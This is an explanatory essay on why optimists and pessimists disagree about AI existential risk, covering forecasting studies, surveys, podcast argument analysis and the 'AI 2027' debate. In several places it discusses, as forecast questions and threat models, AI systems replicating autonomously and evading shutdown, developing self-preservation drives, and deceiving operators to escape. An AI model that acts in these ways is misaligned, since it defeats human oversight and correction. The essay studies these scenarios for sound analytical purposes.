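Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. Let U be an existential catastrophe and C a "yes" to the crux question. The value of information is the amount by which one person expects the answer to change their own forecast of U. To measure the distance between a new forecast q and an old forecast p, they used a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

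$$D(q\,\|\,p)=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. D is then the average loss from saying p when q is right. The value of information averages D over the two possible answers:

$$\text{VOI}=P(C)\,D\bigl(P(U|C)\,\|\,P(U)\bigr)+P(\neg C)\,D\bigl(P(U|\neg C)\,\|\,P(U)\bigr)$$

Their example is a forecaster called Alice, who puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she would raise her forecast to 28%. If it doesn't, her forecast must fall to 15.7%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second, and the weighted average is 0.0045.

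That number is hard to interpret on its own, so they compared it with the value of an infallible oracle that tells Alice whether the catastrophe will happen. The oracle would be worth 0.217 to her, so the crux is worth about 2% of the maximum. That share is about as good as for the questions that ranked highest for the concerned group.

Many questions had no value, meaning that the answer would not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. The documentation for *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's data and code for the project, gives the example of Eve, a sceptic who put the risk at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but would have kept the 3% estimate whether or not it happened. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the US government would require tests of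 AI systems before deployment and whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year.

Each group's best question resolving by 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) would halve their estimates of the risk. To the median member of each group, these questions were worth 1.15% and 2.43% of the maximum, respectively. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust as a likely sign of persuasive new evidence, rather than planning to follow the crowd.

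People with very low forecasts also can't expect to learn much. The oracle is worth 0.24 to someone at 25% but only 0.0034 to someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure of the answer. Someone at 0.1% would contradict themselves by giving more than a 10% chance that their forecast will end up above 1%. The sceptics' small expected updates therefore follow largely from their low starting forecasts and are poor evidence that they are closed-minded.

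### The question that would close 5% of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them together. The second measure, the value of discrimination, is the amount by which their disagreement should shrink once they know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the disagreement between two forecasts, a and b, by adding D in both directions, which simplifies to

$$J(a,b)=(a-b)\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

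This is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds, a compromise between the two scales. The value of discrimination is then

$$\text{VOD}=J_{\text{now}}-\bigl[w\,J_{\text{yes}}+(1-w)\,J_{\text{no}}\bigr]$$

where w is a compromise probability of a "yes", found by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

In another of their examples, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) is coming, and Bob gives it a 1% chance. Both think the chance of doom would be 60% if it came. For now, Alice's overall estimate of doom is 60% and Bob's is 1%, so J is 1.28. If the technology arrives, they agree and J falls to 0. If it doesn't, Alice stays at 60%, Bob drops to 0.4% and J rises to about 1.5. With w at 50%, the value of discrimination is about 0.52, or two fifths of their current disagreement.

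No real question came close to that. The strongest was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation. For the median of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would be expected to remove 5.35% of the disagreement. A ten-minute version of the same question scored 5.69%.

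The median pair were a sceptic, alias Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, alias Yael, at 22.9%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the 5.35% as about 1.2 points of the pair's 22.7-point gap, but it is strictly a share of J. Averaging the gap itself over the two answers gives a fall of about one point.

Even that point depends on whose probabilities you use. Yael gave a 31.5% chance of a "yes" and would move to 30.5% after a "yes" or 19.4% after a "no". Weighted by Yael's probabilities, those forecasts average 22.9%, so the gap should stay where it is. Blake gave a "yes" only a 15% chance, which makes a fall in Yael's forecast more likely and should shrink the gap by about 1.8 points. The expected convergence comes almost entirely from their disagreement about what METR will find.

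Answering other questions would increase disagreement. The one about alignment researchers would be expected to increase it by about 10% for the median pair, because concerned participants would react to the answer and most sceptics wouldn't.

The 5% figure is a prediction about one question, and it gives little weight to any answer that both people think unlikely. It therefore doesn't show that priors explain the other 95% of the dispute. Several answers together might account for much more of the dispute than one does. They might also overlap, because if METR finds these abilities, other alarming things have probably happened too. The institute did not ask for forecasts conditional on more than one answer, so its data can't settle this.

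### How much weight the numbers can bear

The gap between the two groups was partly a result of how they were recruited. The institute looked for people whose estimates were below 1% or above 10%, so the medians of 0.1% and 25% don't measure how far apart forecasters and AI experts are in general. Their median estimates for extinction in the 2022 tournament were much closer, at 0.38% and 3%.

Eleven people per group is also too few to rank the questions reliably. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, with repeats allowed. The sceptics' top question ranked above each of their other questions in about 75% of the draws, but the order of many of those other questions was mostly noise. The ranking of the concerned group's leading questions was more stable.

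The forecasts of what people would believe after learning a given answer are even less reliable, and there is little evidence that anyone makes such forecasts well. One question concerned two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected to raise their forecast to 37% if this happened. After an hour with a version of the same question, the figure was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of how policymakers and the public were responding.

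Some answers were logically impossible. The probability of a catastrophe can't be lower than the probability that the crux comes true and a catastrophe follows:

$$P(U)\ge P(C)\,P(U|C)$$

If someone gives a crux a 10% chance of coming true and would put the risk at 50% if it did, their overall risk must be at least 5%, so they can't also say 1%. The institute asked people to revise such answers. Out of 647 sets of forecasts, it dropped six that remained incoherent and seven that implied absolute certainty after a "no". These made up only 2% of the sets, which is reassuring, but four of the 13 came from the question about superforecasters changing their minds, which ranked highest for the sceptics.

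### Do opponents in other fields change their minds?

Two months of work produced little convergence, but scholars in other fields don't often convert one another either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the behavioural sciences. About 34% reported that they or their adversary had updated their views somewhat, 24% reported no updating, and 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. Some in the last group said their project had shown when each side's theory holds.

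No respondent said that the results favoured the other side, while five complained that their adversary hadn't changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied had completed or nearly completed a collaboration. The true record may be worse, because the replies don't include people whose projects collapsed in acrimony.

The 34% can't be compared directly with the AI study. Leaving out the typing error, 15 of the 22 AI participants ended with a different estimate, 11 of them closer to the other side. By that count they were more flexible than the scholars. But many of the changes were tiny, and a scholar who had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% might well have told an interviewer that nothing had changed.

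The scholars also had more reason to change their minds. Their projects produced new data, often from experiments that both sides had helped to design, whereas the AI participants had mainly arguments, many of them familiar, and questions that won't be resolved until 2030. By Bayes' rule, an argument that someone has already taken into account shouldn't change their view a second time. The lack of convergence is roughly what we would expect if the two groups had already absorbed most of each other's evidence, whether they differed in their priors or in how they had read it.

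### What the institute didn't ask

The forecasts can't separate those two explanations. The institute asked participants how likely a catastrophe was, all things considered, but not what they had believed before some agreed piece of evidence, such as the release of GPT-4. The final gap of 5.34 in log-odds therefore combines differences in priors with differences in how participants read the evidence up to May 2023.

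The conditional forecasts contain likelihood ratios for future evidence, such as the first Alice's ratio of about 1.6 for a "yes". These ratios show how participants expected to interpret certain findings, but not how they had interpreted the evidence they already had.

The institute did not measure the cost ratio. It asked participants for the probability of several good and bad futures, including one in which people are much better off. It did not ask them to put numbers on how bad the bad futures would be, how much the benefits of AI are worth, or what risk would justify giving up those benefits. It also did not ask them whether to restrict AI.

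Based on the concerned group's final median forecast, restriction has the lower expected loss if a missed catastrophe is more than 4 times as bad as a needless restriction. Based on the sceptics' median, a missed catastrophe has to be more than about 830 times as bad. If both groups weighed the two errors equally, they would disagree about restriction at any ratio between those figures and agree at any ratio outside them. Many sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high, so some of them may well have considered a missed catastrophe more than 830 times as bad.

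## What do public arguments between optimists and pessimists turn on?

In interviews, essays and podcasts, most people who argue about AI give reasons rather than probabilities. Forecasts like those the Forecasting Research Institute collected show how far apart two people are, but the reasons they give show which claims they disagree about.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) gathered reasons from the Lex Fridman Podcast's long interviews with scientists, executives and writers, covering almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. They conclude that guests who disagree about existential risk differ mainly over how AI works and what it will do, and less over what is desirable.

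### Taking an argument apart

Koçak and colleagues treat an opinion as a conclusion supported by a chain of premises. They sort premises into five types:

- factual, about what is or was the case (nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely)
- forecast, about what will happen (AI systems will eventually modify themselves)
- causal, about what leads to what (developing AI gradually lets engineers add guardrails as they go)
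- definitional, about what a word covers (true connection means being deeply understood)
- evaluative, about what is good or bad (replacing human company with AI is undesirable).

Language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's effects, then extracted the conclusions and premises. They also filled in premises that the argument needed but the guest had not stated. DeepSeek and Claude worked separately at each stage, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Guests left 42.5% of evaluative premises unstated, compared with 9% of factual ones.

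This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions in each of the 9,182 remaining pairs. For the 82% of pairs where the answer was no, they then used the models to look for premises that contradicted each other.

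Each contradiction is a divergence. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one, and a root otherwise. The models found 19,499 divergences about existential risk, including 12,761 roots. All of them come from combining the same 193 conclusions in different ways, so the totals are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error by resampling conclusions instead of pairs.

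### Three debates compared

Guests on a technology podcast state many facts, so we should expect some disagreement about facts. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the roots with its share of the premises. The table gives the share of roots first, with the share of premises in brackets, and includes two other debates, about jobs and AI's effect on human relationships.

| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
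|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up two thirds of the roots of disagreement but less than two fifths of the premises. Both types are overrepresented by well more than the margin of error. Factual premises are far less contentious than their number would suggest. However, this comparison assumes that every premise is equally easy to contradict, and guests are unlikely to deny a factual premise such as "A perpetual motion machine is impossible".

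The argument about jobs is mostly about the future. Optimists expect new work to replace the old, as it has before, while many pessimists think the pattern will break because AI can do mental work. The economist Paul Krugman and the investor Kai-Fu Lee disagreed about only two basic questions. One was whether software could already replace many routine jobs, which measurement can settle. The other was whether it would displace large numbers of workers later, and much of that will become clear with time.

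Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute any such figure, but he preferred real human interaction. Every difference the models found between the two was about values. Across the whole debate, disagreements rooted in values or definitions were more common than the mix of premises would predict, but with only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions to compare, the excess could be due to chance.

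The models' judgments about divergences are less well tested than their reading of individual arguments. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the divergences. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict 74% of the time. When both found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 85% of the time.

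The long time span also creates some disagreement. The models compared what Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in episode 367 with what the investor Ray Dalio said in episode 54. Guests from different years had different evidence, so some of their contradictions might have vanished if they had spoken on the same day.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while his fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Even if "effectively zero" meant 1%, their log-odds would be 9.2 apart, compared with 5.34 for the two groups at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

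On the podcast, LeCun argued that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He expects engineers to build systems as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as they go. He pointed out that engineers made jet engines safe by refining them for decades, without starting from a general theory of jet-engine safety. He also argued that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them, since countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history.

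Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Such a guarantee would require writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while it rewrites itself and hostile people tamper with it. He added that mathematical verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and that an existential failure would leave no chance to try again.

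The models found seven divergences and three roots:

- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety work to keep up? (forecast)
- Could good AI systems contain rogue ones, so that people could recover from a failure? (causal)
- Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about a failure nobody could recover from? (factual)

The other four disagreements follow from the forecast. They are about whether guardrails would hold, whether anyone could verify that a machine is obedient, whether better systems are also safer, and whether jet engines or perpetual motion machines are the better comparison.

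This usefully reduces two long interviews to three questions, none of them about values. But the second and third both set a claim of LeCun's against Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, so they may be one disagreement. If so, the pair has two root disagreements, not three, and the count depends partly on how finely the models divide an argument.

### From premises to the margin

The five types correspond only loosely to the three inputs to a verdict. Evaluative premises come closest, since they mostly affect the cost ratio. Forecasts are much harder to place, because a forecast is what someone believes after combining a prior with evidence. LeCun's expectation of gradual progress could come from the history of other technologies, which would be part of his prior, or from what he has seen recent AI systems do, which would be evidence.

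Factual premises determine what evidence there is to interpret. Two people who disagree about whether a test result is genuine might give it the same likelihood ratio if they both accepted it as genuine.

A causal belief can affect the prior and the likelihood ratio at the same time. One optimistic argument from the podcast is that AI has no urge to survive or dominate, because natural selection gave animals those drives and AI did not evolve. Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI develops such drives anyway, and a pessimist thinks there is a 50% chance. They agree on everything else. Both put the probability of danger at 20% if the drives emerge and 1% if they don't. Both also expect a test to catch a model resisting shutdown 80% of the time if the drives emerge and 20% of the time if they don't, whether or not the model would go on to cause a catastrophe. (These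 figures are invented.)

| | Pessimist | Optimist | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of danger | 10.5% | 2.9% | 1.37 |
| Likelihood ratio if the model resists shutdown | 1.65 | 2.46 | −0.40 |
| Probability of danger after the test | 16.2% | 6.8% | 0.97 |

One disagreement, about drives, affects the first two rows in opposite directions. The optimist starts with a lower estimate of the danger but finds the result more alarming, because it suggests that he or she was wrong about how AI develops. Someone who saw only the table might think the two disagreed about two things.

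Causal beliefs can also affect the cost ratio. If good AI systems could contain rogue ones, as LeCun thinks, then wrongly treating AI as safe would do less damage. The models and Koçak and colleagues both classify this as a causal disagreement, but it concerns the size of the harm as well as its probability.

When people define a catastrophe differently, they are estimating the probability of different events. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study raised a forecast after rereading what counted as a catastrophe, without any new evidence. Anyone comparing two people's priors first needs to check that both are for the same event.

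The evaluative category also contains some disputes that have nothing to do with costs. When the models' label for a divergence fell outside the five types, Koçak and colleagues assigned it a type themselves. They classed disputes over whether evidence or probability estimates are valid grounds for belief as evaluative. In one of these, the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed about whether assigning probabilities is valid. But the models classed a similar dispute about evidence and probability as factual. In that one, the investor Marc Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk make no testable claims, while the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how an AI system might deceive its operators and escape. Koçak and colleagues reassigned only 11 divergences, so their choices barely affect the totals, but the models may have made similar choices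 in other cases.

### Are values a small part of the disagreement?

Evaluative premises account for only 11.1% of the roots on existential risk. Counting roots doesn't measure how much they matter, so values may explain a larger or smaller share of the disagreement.

Suppose two people have nine root disagreements. Eight are about probability, and each multiplies the pessimist's odds of danger by 1.3. The ninth is about values and makes the pessimist's cost ratio 100 times the optimist's. The disagreement about values is only one of the nine, but it accounts for 69% of the gap between the two margins. Counting root disagreements gives the right share of the gap for each kind only if they are all about the same size.

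People can also agree about values in general terms and still have very different cost ratios. Koçak and colleagues point out that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. Someone with a cost ratio of 100 would agree, and so would someone with a ratio of a million. That difference could determine whether they want a pause, but they could argue about how likely catastrophe is without mentioning their ratios.

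Many of the conclusions can be defended without comparing the harms of different errors. For example, "Catastrophic risks are overstated" is a claim about the world. Values came up more readily when a guest recommended action. Altman and Dalio both expected automation to eliminate jobs, but Altman thought the change was no cause for concern, while Dalio called for emergency planning. Two of the four roots of their disagreement were about values.

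Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that guests leave their values unstated. They reply that the models recovered unstated premises, and that the Forecasting Research Institute also found little moral conflict when opponents spent two months together. But the models can recover a value only if the guest's argument needs it, so they would miss a cost ratio that the argument never uses. The institute's study is also weak support, because the researchers did not ask participants how they weighed harms against lost benefits.

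The shortage of evaluative disagreement is also less robust than the other results. If we count all divergences instead of only roots, evaluative ones make up 16.1%, close to their 16.6% share of premises. The shortage appears only after the models classify some divergences as derivative, and DeepSeek and Claude both matched the final classification in 72.5% of cases.

Optimists and pessimists seem to spend most of their time arguing about what AI will do and why. This is good evidence of where their arguments conflict, but much weaker evidence of what would change their minds.

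### Asking the experts directly

Field asked AI experts what they believed instead of inferring it from interviews. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Two thirds of respondents were academics. Only 9.3% were safety researchers, so the averages for that group are based on at most about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

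Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In this survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
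| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field describes two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tend to think the risks are overstated, AI won't have goals of its own and we can switch it off. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect self-preservation drives and to take catastrophic risks seriously. Koçak and colleagues found a similar split in causal arguments on the podcast, with optimists describing AI as something people design and pessimists describing it as something whose behaviour emerges.

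The averages suggest, though, that safety researchers differ from their colleagues more about whether people could stop AI than about what drives it would develop. The three professions are about a point and a half apart on whether we could turn AI off, but only about a third of a point apart on whether it will develop self-preservation drives.

The survey also shows that people can consider the danger low and still think it deserves concern. In it, 43% of respondents called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions. Someone who assigns catastrophe a fairly low probability but uses a high cost ratio could easily give both answers.

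Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The correlation may also arise partly because people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics' median forecast barely moved, although they had studied the case for worry at length.

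Field's own experiment gives little support to the idea that reading would change minds. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages, then asked for their ratings again. Three passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, and reading one short passage is a weak test of the idea.

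### What named opponents agree on

Two widely read essays from April 2025 set out the disagreement between optimists and pessimists in more detail. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems taking over AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world over decades.

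In July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) later set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Much of the agreement depends on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They think AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and they agree that nobody has solved alignment.

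They still disagree about four things:

- **When strong AGI will arrive.** In November 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.
- **What limits progress.** The *AI 2027* side expects a sharp acceleration once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress also requires feedback from use in the real world, which takes time.
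- **What benchmarks measure.** Both sides see a gap between test scores and usefulness, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much wider.
- **Whether people can control AI without aligning it.** Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards will help. The *AI 2027* side agrees for weaker systems but expects those safeguards to fail against superhuman ones.

The two sides agree about the near term partly because "probably not" covers any probability below 50%. Both said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but Asterisk notes that the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". Suppose one person gives it a 40% chance of arriving by then and another gives it 2%. Both can say it probably won't. If it does arrive, the odds in favour of the first person's view rise by a factor of 20. If it doesn't, they fall by only about 39%, so a few years without strong AGI would do little to settle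 the argument.

The *AI 2027* side has been changing its forecasts as evidence comes in. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Kokotajlo and Lifland spent 2025 pushing back their forecasts of when AI will be able to outdo the best human programmers, then brought them forward at the start of 2026. The side's own *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

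### Why there is no obvious middle position

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that each side has a worldview in which assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence support one another. In their view, a reader therefore can't settle the disagreement by choosing a probability of strong AGI between the two sides' estimates, and taking some beliefs from each side may produce a position that contradicts itself. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

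Each side's theory of how AI changes society determines how much weight it gives to new evidence. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI changes society when people deploy it, and that institutions, regulations and habits slow this down however capable the models are. On this view, news about capabilities has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so a disappointing model such as GPT-5 shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to the argument, and a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone less so. The *AI 2027* side regards some tests of AI's research ability as important evidence, because they think automated research would remove the other obstacles.

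AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, also calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic", but traces it to a more specific prediction. It expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and the resulting systems to make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor say this isn't a crux for them, because better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the technology. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself this way, which by the usual definition makes it a crux for them too, though perhaps a smaller one.

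The two sides disagree even about how AI is used today. To show how fast AI is spreading, AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys asked different questions, so each side can find support in the data. Studying what doctors do with AI more closely could resolve much of this disagreement.

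Some of the conflict is about definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, because people are already close to the limit. AI Futures Project replied that evolution had no reason to leave humans at the limit of what is possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so an argument about evolved brains doesn't address their claim. The two sides may still disagree once they use the same definition, but they can't measure by how much until then.

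Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether to use probabilities. AI Futures Project quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody can give a well-founded probability of AI catastrophe, because there is no useful set of similar past cases and no precise model. It replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that it is a mistake to treat an uncertain danger as zero. When one side won't state a prior, we can't measure how much of the disagreement comes from different priors.

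### Policies that both sides accept

Despite all this, the two sides support many of the same policies. Kapoor and colleagues agree that:

- AI developers should disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe
- independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training
- governments should protect whistleblowers, make room for independent safety research and build up their own technical expertise
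- current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres
- governments should watch for companies making rapid advances in secret.

They also agree that it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, because people benefit from them and learn about their weaknesses.

The danger threshold helps explain how people with such different expectations can agree on this list. An unnecessary audit does little harm compared with a disaster that an audit could have prevented. The cost ratio for audits is therefore high and the threshold low, so both sides' estimates of the danger can be above it. An unnecessary ban on advanced AI would do far more harm, so its threshold is higher and may fall between the two sides' estimates. The two sides can therefore really agree on policies like audits without having moved closer on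 how dangerous AI is.

Narayanan and Kapoor do disagree with AI Futures Project when reducing one risk might increase another. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected harms. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, arguing that such limits would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. AI Futures Project replies that most proposed limits apply to large companies or take the form of treaties between countries, and that these would reduce the concentration of power. It regards Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies", but wants any trade-off to give serious weight to the possibility that AI is the greatest challenge humanity has faced.

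*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND Corporation, takes a different approach to finding agreement. It starts from what people would need to benefit from AI and names two requirements that depend on each other. Humans must be able to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their own lives, and rival powers must be stable enough for anyone to build such an arrangement. Yuan's (2026) summary for Chinese readers, which has the same title, highlights the paper's claim that neither the United States nor China wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.

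An optimist and a pessimist could both accept these aims without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe, which makes them a promising basis for negotiation. But accepting the aims doesn't settle how much progress to give up to secure them. Two governments that both want to keep control of their future could still disagree about whether a particular AI system threatens it, and about how much they would give up to remove the threat.

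## How much of the gap comes from different starting probabilities?

People rarely give probabilities when they argue in public, so the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study is still the clearest measure of how far apart two starting points can be. The median sceptic began at 0.10% (odds of 1 to 999) and the median concerned participant at 25% (odds of 1 to 3). The concerned group's odds were therefore 333 times the sceptics', a gap of 5.8 in log-odds.

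In the worked example of a company releasing a model, a flag from the evaluation multiplied the odds of danger by 8. The median sceptic would need three independent flags of that strength to exceed the median concerned participant's starting probability. The two medians aren't pure priors, but we can still ask why they are so far apart.

### Which past cases count

A starting probability can come from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate a base rate. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. New technologies take a long time to spread, and some past alarms about technology, such as the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, were followed by little harm. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, which on most continents included the extinction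 of many large mammals.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has survived for 3,000 centuries and that half of the species in the other reference class died out. Humanity's record suggests a risk of extinction of at most about 1 in 3,000 per century, or 0.03%. Someone who weights the two classes equally when estimating the risk from AI gets about 25%, the concerned group's median. Getting the sceptics' median of 0.10% would require giving the species class a weight of about 1 in 750. Even a weight of 1% would produce a risk of about 0.5%, five times the sceptics' median.

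A concerned participant, alias Wesley, made a similar point when the institute asked for each side's best arguments. Wesley wrote that people should be wary of very confident priors, since different reference classes lead to different priors. That counts against very low estimates, because a small doubt about the reference class is enough to raise them.

The sceptics, though, disputed the base rate within the species class. A sceptic with the alias Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. If the right base rate for a species in humanity's position is 1% instead of 50%, someone can give the class a weight of 7% and still end up at 0.10%. Teshi, on the concerned side, thought AI could be dangerous without being hostile. People have reshaped most of the planet's surface for their own purposes, and other mammals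 have lived or died as a result.

Some concerned participants doubted that reference classes were much use, because AI might change the world too radically for old base rates to apply. They preferred to argue directly about what AI systems would do. Wesley still conceded that many reference classes point strongly against explosive economic growth. Nobody has a rule for deciding which past cases resemble an event that has never happened, so more historical research might narrow this disagreement but probably wouldn't end it.

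### The same four steps, multiplied two ways

Teshi also noticed that the two groups calculated the risk differently. Sceptics usually listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their estimated probabilities, which gave a low risk. Many concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiplied those probabilities, which gave a low chance of survival. Teshi called the sceptics' method "default-success" and the other "default-failure".

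Suppose there are four safeguards against catastrophe, each with a 50% chance of holding, independently of the others:

- developers give advanced AI safe goals
- tests catch the systems whose goals are unsafe
- people shut those systems down in time
- other defences stop any that remain from killing everyone.

If catastrophe requires all four steps to fail, its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If survival requires all four to hold, the probability of catastrophe is about 94%. These two estimates differ by 5.4 in log-odds, almost as much as the two groups do, even though both use the same probability for every step.

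So the disagreement here is about how many of the safeguards have to work. In the sceptical calculation they are backups for one another, so one success is enough, while in the concerned calculation all of them must succeed. If any two are enough, the risk is 5/16, or 31%, which is not far from the concerned group's median.

A person's overall estimate may therefore be a poor guide to how much they trust any particular safeguard. If all four safeguards must fail to cause a catastrophe, an 18% chance of failure for each gives the sceptics' 0.10%. If one failure is enough, a chance of only 7% for each gives the concerned group's 25%. A concerned participant could therefore trust every safeguard more than a sceptic does and still be far more worried.

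The calculations also depend on how many steps you divide a story into and whether you treat those steps as independent. Adding steps lowers the product unless you raise the probability of each step to compensate. The steps probably aren't independent, because a reckless race between companies could weaken all four safeguards at once. If the safeguards always held or failed together, the risk would be 50% on either method, so the more closely the steps are linked, the less it matters which outcome you treat as the default.

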